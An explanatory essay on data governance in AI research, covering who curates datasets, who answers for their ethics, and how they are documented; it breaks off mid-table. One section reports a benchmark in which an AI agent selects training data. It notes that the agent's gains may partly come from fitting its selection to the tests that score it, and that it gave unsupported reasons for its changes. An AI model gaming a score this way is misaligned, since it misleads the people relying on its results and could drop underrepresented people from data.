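# Data governance in AI research: who curates datasets, who answers for their ethics, and how they are documented

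## What data governance means in AI research

Data governance in AI research means the rules, roles and procedures that determine who may collect, change, share, use and delete the data in a dataset, and who is responsible for it. A dataset is an organised collection of text, images, recordings or other data that researchers use to train an AI system, test it or study how it behaves. Many people are involved in each dataset. Some write the posts or take the photographs, a university or company team gathers them, paid workers label them, a website stores the result, and strangers download it for purposes the team may never learn about.

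The term "data governance" developed in business. According to *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), Khatri and Brown divided it in 2010 into five areas of decision (principles, quality, metadata, access and life cycle) and asked who holds the right to decide in each. Metadata is structured information about data, such as its format, source and licence. A 2019 review by Abraham and colleagues similarly centres on decision rights and on accountability for how people value, create, consume and control data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) takes that review as one of its starting points.

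Both definitions are written for firms. A firm owns its customer records, can inventory them, and has a board or chief data officer who can be held to account. A research dataset often has none of these. Its contents may belong to thousands of people in dozens of countries, its creators may have changed jobs, and nobody has authority over those who already hold a copy. Darapaneni and colleagues extend the definition from the organisation to the society around it, arguing that one firm's failure affects people who never signed a contract with it. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, go further. They were planning how to manage the training text for a language model that more than a thousand volunteers and researchers in 60 countries were building, and they treat governance as something that data subjects, rights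 holders, hosts and model developers must work out together.

### Governance, management, curation and stewardship

Darapaneni and colleagues complain that people in industry use several of these words almost as synonyms, and that firms therefore appoint stewards who have no rules to enforce.

Data management is the technical work of storing, copying, converting and securing data. *Data governance* (2024), a study of supply chains, assigns it to the IT department, which aims to keep data available and is less concerned with how it is used. Curation is choosing, cleaning, organising and describing the data that goes into a dataset. Stewardship is the continuing care of a dataset after release, including access, corrections, versions and withdrawal. Other writers use "stewardship" more broadly. *Data Stewardship Decoded* (Verhulst, 2025) lists four meanings: a set of skills, a job inside an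 organisation, an intermediary body such as a data trust, and a set of principles. The narrow sense fits research datasets best, because the pressing question is usually who still looks after them five years on.

Suppose a woman finds her words in a dataset and wants them removed. Under the scheme of Jernite and colleagues, the governing body needs a rule, suited to the law where she lives, for deciding whether her request is legitimate, and technical staff need tools to find and delete the entry. These measures achieve little if other people have already copied the data, so the body also has to restrict copying beforehand, by technical means or signed agreement.

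Jernite and colleagues separate governance, which concerns access, control and exchange between parties, from work on the data itself, such as selection and curation. This is a sensible way to divide tasks, but the two overlap. A curator who includes a patients' forum, for example, also decides whose illnesses the dataset will expose.

### The life of a dataset

Most of the people whose posts, publications, speech or pictures end up in a dataset produced them for other purposes. Often a platform such as a social network holds this material. Data subjects are the people whom the data describes, shows or identifies, and they need not be its authors. For example, when a mother writes about her son's illness, he is a data subject too.

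Next, dataset creators compile the dataset and release it. For large datasets, they often scrape the web, using a program to copy pages in bulk. According to *Data Governance for the Machine Learning Pipeline*, a chapter in the community data science handbook The Turing Way, ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, drew on image-hosting sites such as Flickr, and the LAION collections came from Common Crawl, an archive of crawled web pages. Scraped text and pictures may come without any record of their licence.

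Creators then filter the data, removing material that is offensive, useless or too personal. Filtering is hard. When BigCode, an open project that trains models on computer code, tried to remove details such as passwords and email addresses, neither pattern-matching rules nor commercial software worked well enough, so the project had crowdworkers mark up examples by hand.

Data workers do most of the labelling. Creators pay them to collect, label or check data, often through an online platform. The creators write the instructions and decide how many workers must agree before a label is accepted. In *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how the field makes and uses data, Paullada, Raji and colleagues report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet using its original procedure, different thresholds of agreement produced vastly different datasets. The creators also write the documentation,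 such as a datasheet, which answers a fixed set of questions about why and how they made the dataset.

Publishing a dataset involves a host, the repository or platform from which others download it, and often a conference, whose reviewers judge the accompanying paper. Hosts differ in how much they govern. The Linguistic Data Consortium and similar bodies fully control how members may use and share a dataset, and data subjects generally cannot see or contest those decisions. Open repositories such as Hugging Face rely on uploaders to determine whether there are legal grounds for using the data, but uploaders often lack the money or expertise to do so. Jernite and colleagues made both criticisms in 2022, when three of them worked at Hugging Face.

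A downstream user is anyone who trains, tests or builds something with a dataset that others made and released. Some downstream users produce derived datasets by filtering, relabelling, extending or combining existing ones. For instance, VQA-CP redistributes the entries of VQA, a set of questions about pictures, between the training and test portions. People who appear in an original dataset can also appear in datasets derived from it, whose makers may have had no contact with the original team.

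Withdrawal, in which a creator or host removes a dataset from use, only partly ends the dataset's life cycle. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code from The Stack, its dataset of source code, but according to The Turing Way, these requests affect only future versions.

Published lists of the parties involved in data governance are incomplete. Jernite and colleagues name seven kinds of stakeholder, including the people affected by the finished AI systems, but omit data workers. The Turing Way includes annotators. Neither list includes conferences, which have more power than most of the parties listed because they can refuse to publish dataset papers.

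### An invented example: the forum dataset

In a hypothetical project, a university team downloads 200,000 public posts from a health forum, pays 40 crowdworkers to label the mood of each post, and publishes the result under an open licence. If every post gets a single label, the workers read an average of 5,000 posts each. These steps are all ordinary, and each raises a question about data governance.

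| Step | Who acts | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Forum members, the forum's operator | Is a post that anyone can read therefore available for research? |
| Collection | The team | Whose permission does the team need: the members', the operator's, the university's? |
| Filtering | The team | What must it cut so that a web search for a sentence does not lead back to the person who wrote it? |
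| Labelling | The 40 crowdworkers | Whose reading of a sad post counts, and what does the team owe people who read thousands of them? |
| Documentation | The team | Should it name the forum, which helps users check the data and helps anyone else find the members? |
| Publication | The host, conference reviewers | Can the team put an open licence on words that other people wrote, and who checks? |
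| Reuse | Downstream users | May an insurance company train a model on the posts? |
| Derived datasets | Downstream users | If another team merges the posts with a second source, who answers for the combination? |
| Withdrawal | The team, the host, a forum member | A member deletes her post from the forum. What should happen to the copies? |

### From scraping to rules

Such a dataset would have drawn little comment fifteen years ago. In the late 2000s researchers came to see careful expert annotation as slow and expensive, and turned to mass collection from the web and to crowdworkers. Two large image collections, Tiny Images and ImageNet, date from 2008 and 2009. Paullada and colleagues, borrowing a term from Jo and Gebru, call the attitude of the period "laissez-faire" and quote one data scientist's description of it: "if it is available to us, we ingest it". Text collections grew even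 faster. Google trained its 2018 language model, BERT, on 3.3 billion words. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which it presented in 2022, on more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that such models process.

Around 2018, three groups of researchers proposed standard ways of documenting a dataset, including datasheets. In 2019, Crawford and Paglen showed that ImageNet's categories for pictures of people included racial slurs and other insults, and a large portion of the dataset was removed in response. Prabhu and Birhane's 2020 examination of related collections led to the complete removal of Tiny Images. The pressure had so far come from critics, but in 2021 a major conference began to write rules.

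### The NeurIPS datasets track

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 and is one of the leading conferences in machine learning, a field that publishes much of its best work at conferences rather than in journals. NeurIPS reports that its 2025 meeting had about 26,000 registrants and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions.

For most of its history, NeurIPS accepted few papers about datasets. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung report that fewer than five accepted papers a year proposed a new dataset, partly because the reviewing guidelines suited papers about algorithms. Their remedy was a separate track for datasets and for benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems. Authors had to explain, in a form of their choice, how they had collected the data, how others should use it responsibly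 and how they would maintain it. After publication, they remained responsible for keeping the data accessible and dealing with problems such as violations of someone's rights.

The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track received 484 submissions in its first year, 2021, and accepted 174, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. Submissions therefore doubled over the two years to 2023, nearly doubled again in 2024, and rose by about 10% in 2025. This growth is slower than the organisers have described elsewhere, where they said submissions doubled every year through 2024.

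In 2025 the NeurIPS organisers, who had previously left the choice to authors, began requiring them to place datasets in a lasting public repository and describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format. For 2026 they also requested Croissant's responsible AI fields, which cover matters such as limitations and biases, and warned that the chairs could reject a paper without review if reviewers could not access its data.

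The track also changed its name in 2026, to Evaluations & Datasets. NeurIPS explained that disagreements about results often stem from how researchers tested their systems, so evaluation deserves study in its own right. The track still accepts datasets for any purpose, including training, but authors must now state what claims the data can support and under what assumptions. A large dataset without a stated problem is no longer enough. The first meeting under the new name opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Comparisons between 2026 and earlier years will need care because the wider scope invites more papers that contain no new dataset.

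The track is a convenient place to study dataset practice because its papers and datasets are public. NeurIPS found that over 80% of the papers accepted in 2025 used one of four hosts (Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse and OpenML), so a researcher can use a short script to read hundreds of records in a common format. The organisers also surveyed 851 authors and 155 reviewers about the new requirements.

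The sample is still unusual. The chairs accepted only 25.3% of submissions in 2024, which gives authors a reason to document their work that someone uploading a dataset to Hugging Face does not have. The sample also leans towards tests, since 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation.

Jernite and colleagues describe outsiders trying to rebuild training data that companies had kept private, such as the web text behind OpenAI's GPT-2. C4, the dataset Google used to train its T5 model, stayed unreleased for almost two years, until the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, recreated and shared it. Research on how teams manage data during training and evaluation is also thin, and the Open Data Institute (ODI) called for more of it after reviewing the literature.

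If datasets reviewed at NeurIPS have gaps in their records, academic datasets released without any review probably have worse ones. The same inference doesn't hold for companies. A firm with a legal department may keep stricter internal records than any university team, or it may keep almost none, and outsiders can't tell which.

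## Curation: who makes and selects the data

When machine-learning researchers say they curated a dataset, they usually mean they collected and filtered data. Librarians and archivists mean much more by curation. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) compared the two fields in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* and then tried to judge machine-learning datasets by archival standards.

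For an archivist, curation means managing data throughout its life, from the decision to collect it to its upkeep decades later, so it includes stewardship. The Digital Curation Centre, a British advisory body, divides the work into eight stages: conceptualise, create or receive, appraise and select, ingest, preserve, store, provide access, and transform. Each stage has set tasks, people responsible for them, and written policies that others can hold them to.

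Archivists and machine learning researchers differ most over appraisal, which means deciding what to keep and what to discard. Archivists discard material to reduce storage costs, make the rest easier to find and preserve, and comply with the law. They write their criteria into an appraisal policy and set a date to review the material. In many branches of machine learning, researchers collect as much data as they can and present the size of the dataset as a contribution in itself. An archivist asked to collect the 200,000 posts from the invented health forum would first have to decide whether anyone should collect them, and record that decision.

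### Shared words, different meanings

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a rubric with 19 dimensions, including ethicality, representativeness, reliability and environmental footprint. Each dimension has a minimum standard, which a dataset's documentation passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, marked none, partial or full. Members of the team applied the rubric to 25 randomly chosen datasets from the NeurIPS track, five for practice and 20 in three further rounds, and revised it as they went.

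Some of their disagreements came from what they call false friends, words that both fields use in different senses. Engineers call a system reliable if it performs consistently, while archivists call data reliable if it can stand for the facts it is about. One rater gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan. Another gave it none because the documentation did not discuss whether the data would stay true to those facts once other people repurposed it. The forum dataset could be reliable to an engineer if it stayed online and was never altered, but an archivist could still find it unreliable because its mood labels recorded the guesses of tired strangers.

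The raters had a different problem with "integrity", which archivists use to describe material that is complete and unaltered. They could not settle whether to apply it to the data as collected, to its handling, or to the finished dataset. Their confusion is understandable, because every filter deliberately alters the data. For datasets built from older ones, Bhardwaj and colleagues borrow the archival idea of a chain of custody, in which creators document everything they did themselves and point to other people's documentation for the rest.

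Raters disagreed on 32% of ratings in the practice round and 7% in the last round. Bhardwaj and colleagues could not tell how much of this drop came from a clearer rubric and how much from raters growing used to it. They also concede that it may be unreasonable to expect machine-learning experts to learn this much about curation first. If a conference simply added archival terms to its review form, reviewers would probably misread the questions and still answer them confidently.

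### The people who compile datasets

Archives hire curators, but in machine learning the job tends to fall to whoever needs the data, as Orr and Crawford found in *Building Better Datasets* (2024). They looked for the creators of the most cited recent datasets and of the datasets behind large commercial models such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. They wrote to 47 people and, between July and September 2022, interviewed the 18 who agreed. Twelve had worked at universities while making their datasets, four at non-profits and two at companies. Their datasets included Common Crawl, C4, the LAION collections and GLUE, a widely used set of language tests.

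People who created some of the field's most influential datasets did not describe the work as a profession. McAuley, who made a well-known collection of Amazon reviews, called dataset creation "just something people do." One of C4's creators did not identify as a "dataset person". Some regarded the work as a monotonous chore that had to be done before anyone could build a model. The creators had met the same difficulties with quality, privacy, copyright and representation, and Oršolić, who worked on the satellite-image dataset WorldStrat, said "there's no real guidelines" for handling them. Datasheets already existed, but these creators wanted help with making a dataset as well as describing it.

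Curators improvised within their budgets. One team filmed people assembling IKEA furniture and varied the rooms and furniture so that a model could not guess the action from the background. But most of the people filmed were students from the team's own computer science department, only a quarter were women, and the team lacked the resources to recruit more widely. When the team ran off-the-shelf software for estimating body posture on the recordings, it performed worse on the women. The team suspected that the datasets used to train the software contained too little variety of clothing. If so, a gap in earlier datasets had affected the team's results, and the limited range of people in its own dataset could cause similar problems for later users.

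Orr and Crawford approached some participants because of their publicly expressed interest in responsible practice, and 29 of the 47 people they contacted did not take part. The sample therefore probably leans towards creators who think about responsible practice more than most. This makes the lack of guidelines more notable, since less interested creators are unlikely to have had better ones.

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 30 curators, held between November 2023 and March 2024. Each curator had made at least one dataset of images, text or both that was meant to be fair. The participants supplied their own definitions of fairness. Some defined it by who appears in the data, others by how the project pays and credits people, and others by whether the result is open to inspection.

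The obstacles to curating fair datasets were mostly practical. One curator found plenty of web photographs from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from Africa or the Middle East. Another, who was not allowed to scrape, downloaded material by hand for two years. A third offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label radiology images and still had trouble hiring them. A fourth doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large, and such doubts pushed some curators towards small datasets for testing. This may partly explain why so many of the carefully documented datasets at NeurIPS are for testing.

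For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa in mid-2020. The participants were applying AI to areas such as cancer detection, farming and loans. They said that new models brought publications, jobs and prestige, while nobody tracked or rewarded improvements to data. Their courses had used small, clean datasets, but at work 74% had to collect data from scratch, often through local partners.

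Sambasivan and colleagues called the results "data cascades", in which an early problem with data compounds into later failures. Of their 53 participants, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. In one case, models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed in clinics when specks of dust got onto the images. The percentages come from participants' reports about deployed systems, and only nine participants worked in universities, so the figures do not measure how often research datasets go wrong. The study's account of incentives applies better to research, and one of GLUE's creators gave Orr and Crawford a similar account two years later.

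Companies can appoint someone to be in charge of their data, but responsibility may still be divided among teams. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Many worked on self-driving cars and similar systems, where bad data can kill people. Even there, one team was responsible for a data source, another for a model and another for a check, and almost nobody was responsible for the whole chain. A defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. The sample is small and weighted towards the car industry, but it suggests that appointing data managers has not by itself produced curators in the archival sense.

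### How few places the data comes from

Making a dataset is slow and poorly rewarded, so most researchers use someone else's. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how evenly the papers on each task, such as facial recognition, were spread across the available datasets between 2015 and 2020. Its data came from Papers With Code, which researchers at Facebook created to catalogue machine-learning papers and datasets.

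Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unevenly researchers on each task use datasets. It is the average difference in use between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. They multiplied this by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means that researchers use every dataset equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task scored 0.60. A task with five datasets would get that score if, out of 100 uses, one dataset accounted for 68 and the other four for 8 each. Adjusted for the size and age of tasks, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the increase was weaker in language research.

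Koch and colleagues traced popular datasets to institutions by looking up the employer of the last author, usually the senior one, on the paper introducing each dataset. Across 1,933 datasets and 43,140 uses, they found that researchers at "just a handful of elite institutions" had introduced the dominant ones. This method credits a dataset made by several laboratories to only one of them and leaves out everyone who labelled it. The concentration helps researchers compare results on shared datasets, and rich institutions can pay for work that others could not afford. But when a few teams overlook something, the omission affects research across much of the field.

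More recent measurements cover countries and languages, so they cannot show whether the institutional pattern has changed. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) compiles 13,462 records of datasets from language-research papers published up to 2025, and compares the countries each dataset represents with the countries where its creators worked. A language model extracted the details, and human reviewers checked samples. Only 18.2% of the records had clear evidence of which country the data represents. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to analyse, fewer than half of the datasets were made with any local institution, so people abroad usually decide what the data about those countries contains.

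Downloads are even more concentrated in English than the datasets themselves. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume of data on Hugging Face and 79.4% of all downloads to date, although English speakers are 18.5% of the world's population. In the 30 days before the November 2025 count, the English-only share of downloads was 67.6%, and multilingual datasets that include English had 20.1%, compared with 11.8% of all downloads to date. Demand may be broadening beyond English-only datasets, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

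### Data workers and the labels they choose

Data workers also curate when they label the items in a dataset, but they seldom decide which labels are available. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced annotation in India, describes how claims that models are neutral shift responsibility for bias onto the "subjectivities" of the people who label the data. Miceli and Posada, whose research it draws on, found that instructions, tools and platforms shape the work. If the forum team's instructions offer only "happy", "sad" and "angry", a worker who reads a post by someone numb with exhaustion has to choose one, and the dataset will record the choice as that worker's judgement.

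When workers disagree about a label, many teams keep the one that most workers chose. A curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed objected that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. But reviewers may treat low agreement as a sign of poor data, so a curator who wants to preserve disagreement has to justify doing so.

Dataset creators often do not know who labelled their data. Companies that supply data workers may withhold the workers' locations and backgrounds and restrict contact with them. One curator believed that pay on a project had been fair across countries but could not get the figures because they were confidential.

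*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes two projects by Tattle, a civic technology organisation in India. The paper's first author followed and assisted both in 2024. One project produced a list of more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The other produced 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle invited social workers, journalists, activists and others who had encountered such abuse to contribute to the datasets, and let them question the design.

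Contributors helped shape the categories. Those working on the list pointed out that some slurs against women also demean sex work as an occupation, and proposed adding "profession" as a category. Those working on the prompts argued that the category "sex-related crimes" should centre on sexual violence. Annotators on ordinary platforms have no obvious way to suggest such changes.

This method cost more. Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour for the prompts, roughly ten times the industry rate in India. MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium that funded the project, accepted it as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that it was unlikely to win money for larger datasets made this way. Most contributors did not want to decide how Tattle should license the data and thought the project's leaders should. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues did not test whether the resulting datasets catch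 more abuse, so the case for the method rests on the gaps that contributors noticed, which would have remained in an instruction sheet written without them.

### When a filter selects the data

No team can read billions of web pages, so large datasets depend on filters, programs that keep or drop each item according to a rule or a score. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that quality filters had removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it did not look like perfect English. Such exclusions are probably unintended, but they result from someone's decision to rely on the filter's score.

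In archival terms, a filter carries out an appraisal policy, and the curator is whoever chose the filter and set its threshold, even if they never looked at what it removed. This definition is easy to apply to a rule such as "drop posts shorter than five words", whose effects anyone can predict, but harder to apply when the filter is a trained model.

An engineer in the study by Gopinath and colleagues described such a case. The team had too many road recordings to check every label by hand, so it trained a first model on the labels and ran it on all the data. Where the model's output was unusually far from the label, the team assumed the label was wrong and redid it. This method finds mistakes on a scale that human reviewers can't match, but the model learned from labels of the same kind and repeats their systematic errors. If most of the forum's crowdworkers label sarcasm as cheerfulness,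 a model trained on their labels will too, and may flag the correct labels from the few workers who recognized the sarcasm.

### When an AI agent selects the data

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can also take over the choice of filter. In its benchmark, Curation-Bench, the agent is a language model that can inspect files and write and run programs. The agent can change only the data, while the model to be trained, the training procedure and the tests are fixed. In the main task it chooses 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 questions and answers about images. The system checks that the selection contains no test questions, trains a model on it and returns the scores on eight tests. The agent then revises its selection, ten times in a standard session.

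| How the training data was chosen | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 28.8 |
| At random | 10,000 | 31.9 |
| LESS, a selection method designed by researchers | 10,000 | 33.6 |
| Claude Code agent, free to choose its approach | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| Claude Code agent, required to adapt published methods | 10,000 | 34.0 (best result 34.9) |
| ICONS, another method designed by researchers | 100,000 | 34.5 |
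| The whole pool | 665,000 | 37.1 |

Working on its own, Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.7, selected 1.5% of the examples and obtained 59% of the benefit of training on the whole pool. Agents based on three other models also beat random selection. LESS, a selection method designed by humans, scored within 0.1 points of Claude Code while using about as much computing as ten of the agent's attempts. The agent saw its test scores after every attempt, so part of its gain may come from fitting the selection to the eight tests used to score it.

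Kang and colleagues were more critical of how the agents searched. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts moved to a new kind of strategy, and 47% were shallow adjustments, such as taking slightly more from one source. In its notes, it gave reasons like "increase diversity" but cited no evidence for them. When the researchers required it to choose and adapt a published method for each attempt, 67% of attempts tried something new and none counted as shallow. The best resulting selection kept the examples that were hardest for the model, except the very hardest, which were probably garbled. It beat ICONS with a tenth of the data, though the average under this requirement did not. When the researchers separately required it to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs, its decisions were better supported but its scores were worse, averaging 32.9. Opus 4.7, the model running the searches,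 also labeled the attempts "new" or "shallow".

Curation-Bench saves every script, selection, score and note, a fuller record than most human teams keep. The record shows what the agent did but often gives little explanation of why. In one session, Claude Code left out all the text-only examples on its first attempt, put 500 back on its third, and dropped them again when the score fell. That is harmless in a contest about images, but if the forum team gave an agent the same freedom, it could drop posts by people with a rare illness because doing so raised the test score.

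Kang and colleagues recommend treating a dataset curated by an agent as a candidate, subject to "human or programmatic review", and warn that an agent may amplify biases or remove underrepresented examples. For data about people, programmatic review alone is not enough, because a program can check for leaked test questions or count the posts from each listed group, but it will miss a group that nobody thought to list. The people who set the agent's goal and publish its selection are still the curators, and at least one of them should read a sample of the examples the agent rejected.

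## Responsibility: who answers for a dataset's ethics

Suppose an insurance company trains a model on the forum dataset and begins refusing cover to people who write the way the forum's depressed members do. When a journalist asks who is responsible, the university team blames the insurer, the insurer points to the open licence, and the host says it only stores files. All three may be right, because "responsible" can mean at least four things.

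### Four senses of responsibility

People are causally responsible for an outcome if their actions helped bring it about. The insurer and the team that scraped the forum are both causally responsible for the refusals. In a thin sense, so are the members who posted, which shows that someone can help cause a harm without being at fault for it.

Role responsibility comes with a position. If the team appoints a doctoral student to maintain the dataset, she has to deal with removal requests, even if she joined after the release and caused none of the problems.

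Answerability means owing an explanation to someone who is entitled to ask for one. A team that builds a dataset from a forum's posts may owe the forum's members an explanation of why it chose their forum, even if that choice never causes harm.

Legal liability means a court or regulator can make a person or organisation pay compensation, delete data or stop an activity. A university can be liable for a project its managers had never heard of, and people who behaved badly without breaking the law may not be liable.

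Disputes about datasets often shift between these senses of responsibility. For example, a critic may ask why a team released a dataset at all, and its creator may reply that nobody can control what strangers do with public data. The creator is denying that the team caused the misuse, but hasn't explained why it released the data.

### The problem of many hands

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), written by eight researchers at Google, is mainly about answerability. It describes accountability as a process with three phases. First, people who made decisions give information to an audience entitled to judge them, such as an auditor or the public. The audience then discusses the information and asks for more. Finally, the audience imposes consequences. The paper's proposals deal with the first phase, because an audience has to know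 about decisions before it can judge them.

Hutchinson and colleagues take a list of barriers to accountability for computer systems from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The most serious one for datasets is the problem of many hands: when many people each contribute a part, no one's contribution looks large enough to blame them for the result. In the forum team, one student wrote the scraper, another drew up the labels, 40 strangers applied them and a supervisor put her name on the paper. Hutchinson and colleagues add that a team may have no settled structure, may take data from third parties and may not know who did the labelling.

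Their remedy is to divide the work into five stages and give each stage a named owner, who writes a document about it:

- **Requirements:** whether anyone needs the data, and for what.
- **Design:** why no existing dataset will do, and which compromises the team accepts.
- **Implementation:** a diary of decisions made along the way, with reasons.
- **Testing:** whether the data meets the requirements, including a deliberate search for ways it could hurt people.
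- **Maintenance:** how someone will find and fix errors later.

If a forum member complains that the mood labels belittle her illness, the diary should show who approved them and why.

Two other barriers to accountability are excuses. People treat flaws in a dataset as unforeseeable accidents, so Hutchinson and colleagues would presume every dataset "guilty until proven innocent". People also blame "the data" for a biased system, as though nobody had chosen that data. Hutchinson and colleagues leave aside the remaining barrier in Nissenbaum's list, which concerns legal liability.

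The scheme borrows from software engineering and needs someone with the authority to appoint owners, but a group of volunteers or a partnership between universities may have no such person. It also provides only information, so even a complete diary changes little if none of its readers can impose consequences. Hutchinson and colleagues did not test the scheme on a real project, and they call for more evidence on what such documentation costs and saves.

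### The argument for holding creators responsible

When a dataset causes trouble, critics usually turn first to the people who made it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Creators choose what goes into the dataset.
2. They know it better than anyone else does.
3. They can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else can.
4. So they are responsible for the harm it does.

Each premise supports a different sense in which dataset creators are responsible. Choosing the data makes them part of the cause, knowing it best makes them the right people to ask for an explanation, and being able to prevent harm easily is a reason to give them duties. None of this makes them legally liable or rules out anyone else's responsibility.

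The first premise still holds when filters are used, since somebody chose them, but it weakens when one dataset is derived from another. YFCC100M contains about 100 million images and videos from the photo site Flickr. It became the source of MegaFace, a facial-recognition dataset that companies, governments and police have used. YFCC100M's makers chose the collection from which MegaFace's makers later selected faces for their own purpose. One of YFCC100M's creators told Orr and Crawford that the team had handled privacy only as a legal matter, partly because it did not know how successful the dataset would be. It seems fair to ask that team why it published so many identifiable faces, and MegaFace's makers why they built a tool for recognising them.

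When a team divides up the work on a dataset, the team can be responsible for a choice that no member remembers making. Each member can then sincerely say that it was someone else's part, which is a good reason to name an owner before work begins.

Dataset creators have much more control over how they collect data than over how others later use it. All 18 creators whom Orr and Crawford interviewed said people had used their datasets in ways they had not expected. For example, researchers used a collection of product reviews meant for recommendation systems to study sentiment. Narayanan, who worked on the emotion-recognition dataset IEMOCAP, described it as a by-product of one particular experiment. Some creators felt powerless to prevent misuse.

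Dataset creators may not know the contents of a very large dataset well, and some problems take years to surface, as ImageNet's offensive labels did. But creators can sometimes fail to foresee a use that was foreseeable. Anyone who publishes a large set of labelled faces can guess that someone will use it for facial recognition. A fair test is whether a careful team would have thought of the use at the time, and a team isn't excused because it never discussed the question.

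The third premise is strongest before release, when one decision covers every future copy. Cornebise, one of the creators of WorldStrat, had earlier developed a dataset of satellite images showing refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. It was never released, because an army or terrorist group might have used it to find targets. Nobody who handled the data after release could have prevented that as easily.

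Dataset creators usually have little control over how a dataset is used after its release. In *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a team at Cornell reviewed 14 image datasets of people that were widely used or publicly criticised, and found only three still officially available. Withdrawal had limited effect. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, which held pictures of about 100,000 people, took it down, but people kept downloading it from the file-sharing site Academic Torrents, and datasets that other researchers had derived from it stayed online. Licence terms also did little to restrict use. About 69% of the images in MegaFace carried licences that prohibited commercial use, but companies obtained the dataset anyway.

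A team with a small budget may be unable to afford even the cheapest precaution. Some dataset creators told Orr and Crawford that they had not curated their data properly because the labour would have been immense. Hutchinson and colleagues are unsympathetic to this defence, arguing that a team cannot afford to create a dataset if it can neither pay to maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained.

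That is a reasonable rule for data about people, since the people described carry most of the risk and had no say in the budget. Applied strictly to every large dataset, it would leave the work to rich companies. Small teams have other options, such as collecting less data or sharing it only after reading each request. The Cornell team recommends reviewing each request when the data is sensitive, and Hutchinson and colleagues favour tight control wherever people may need to challenge what a dataset contains.

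Under this argument, creators are responsible for preventing foreseeable harm before release and for explaining what they collected and why they published it, but not for everything that happens afterwards.

### The other candidates

Employing institutions can answer for a dataset long after its creators have left. Students graduate and researchers change jobs, but the university remains, with money, lawyers and a share of the credit. It can also compare what its staff promised with what they did. The creators of Duke MTMC, a dataset of video of students on campus, admitted that they had filmed outdoors and released the data without protections, both departures from the plan their review board had approved. A check by the university before release might have caught both.

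A review board's approval does not cover every ethical question about a dataset. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) points out that, under US rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Employers can run broader ethics reviews, as Microsoft Research has since 2013.

Conferences control publication, and researchers will change their behaviour to get published. Reviewers also influence how honest dataset creators are. Zamir, who worked on two image and video datasets, told Orr and Crawford that authors who describe a dataset's flaws get rejected more often, because reviewers copy the list of limitations into their reviews. If this is common, conferences share responsibility when authors leave flaws out of their papers.

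Hosts know the most about how a dataset is distributed. A host can stop every download from its own site at once, and it may be the only party able to find out who already has a copy. It is less likely to know where a dataset came from. For example, a member of the public uploaded TweetEval, a set of language tests, to Hugging Face without crediting the original creators, which left them confused and concerned.

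The case for holding downstream users responsible is that they know what they will use the data for. Only the insurer knew that it would use the forum posts to refuse cover, and only the insurer could have tested the model on its own applicants. This case is the strongest of all when the harm comes from how the data is used, but it is weak when the harm comes from how the data was collected, because even a careful insurer cannot supply permission that the forum team never sought.

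The communities described in a dataset know best what it reveals about them. Forum members would see at once that a nickname, a rare diagnosis and a home town together identify someone. That knowledge is a reason to give them a say in the dataset, but it would be perverse to make them responsible for protecting their own privacy. Removal forms tend to do this, since a person has to learn that the dataset exists, find herself in it and then ask to be removed.

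| Actor | Duties it could carry out | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Limit what they collect, explain their choices, decide whether to release | Recall copies or police every use |
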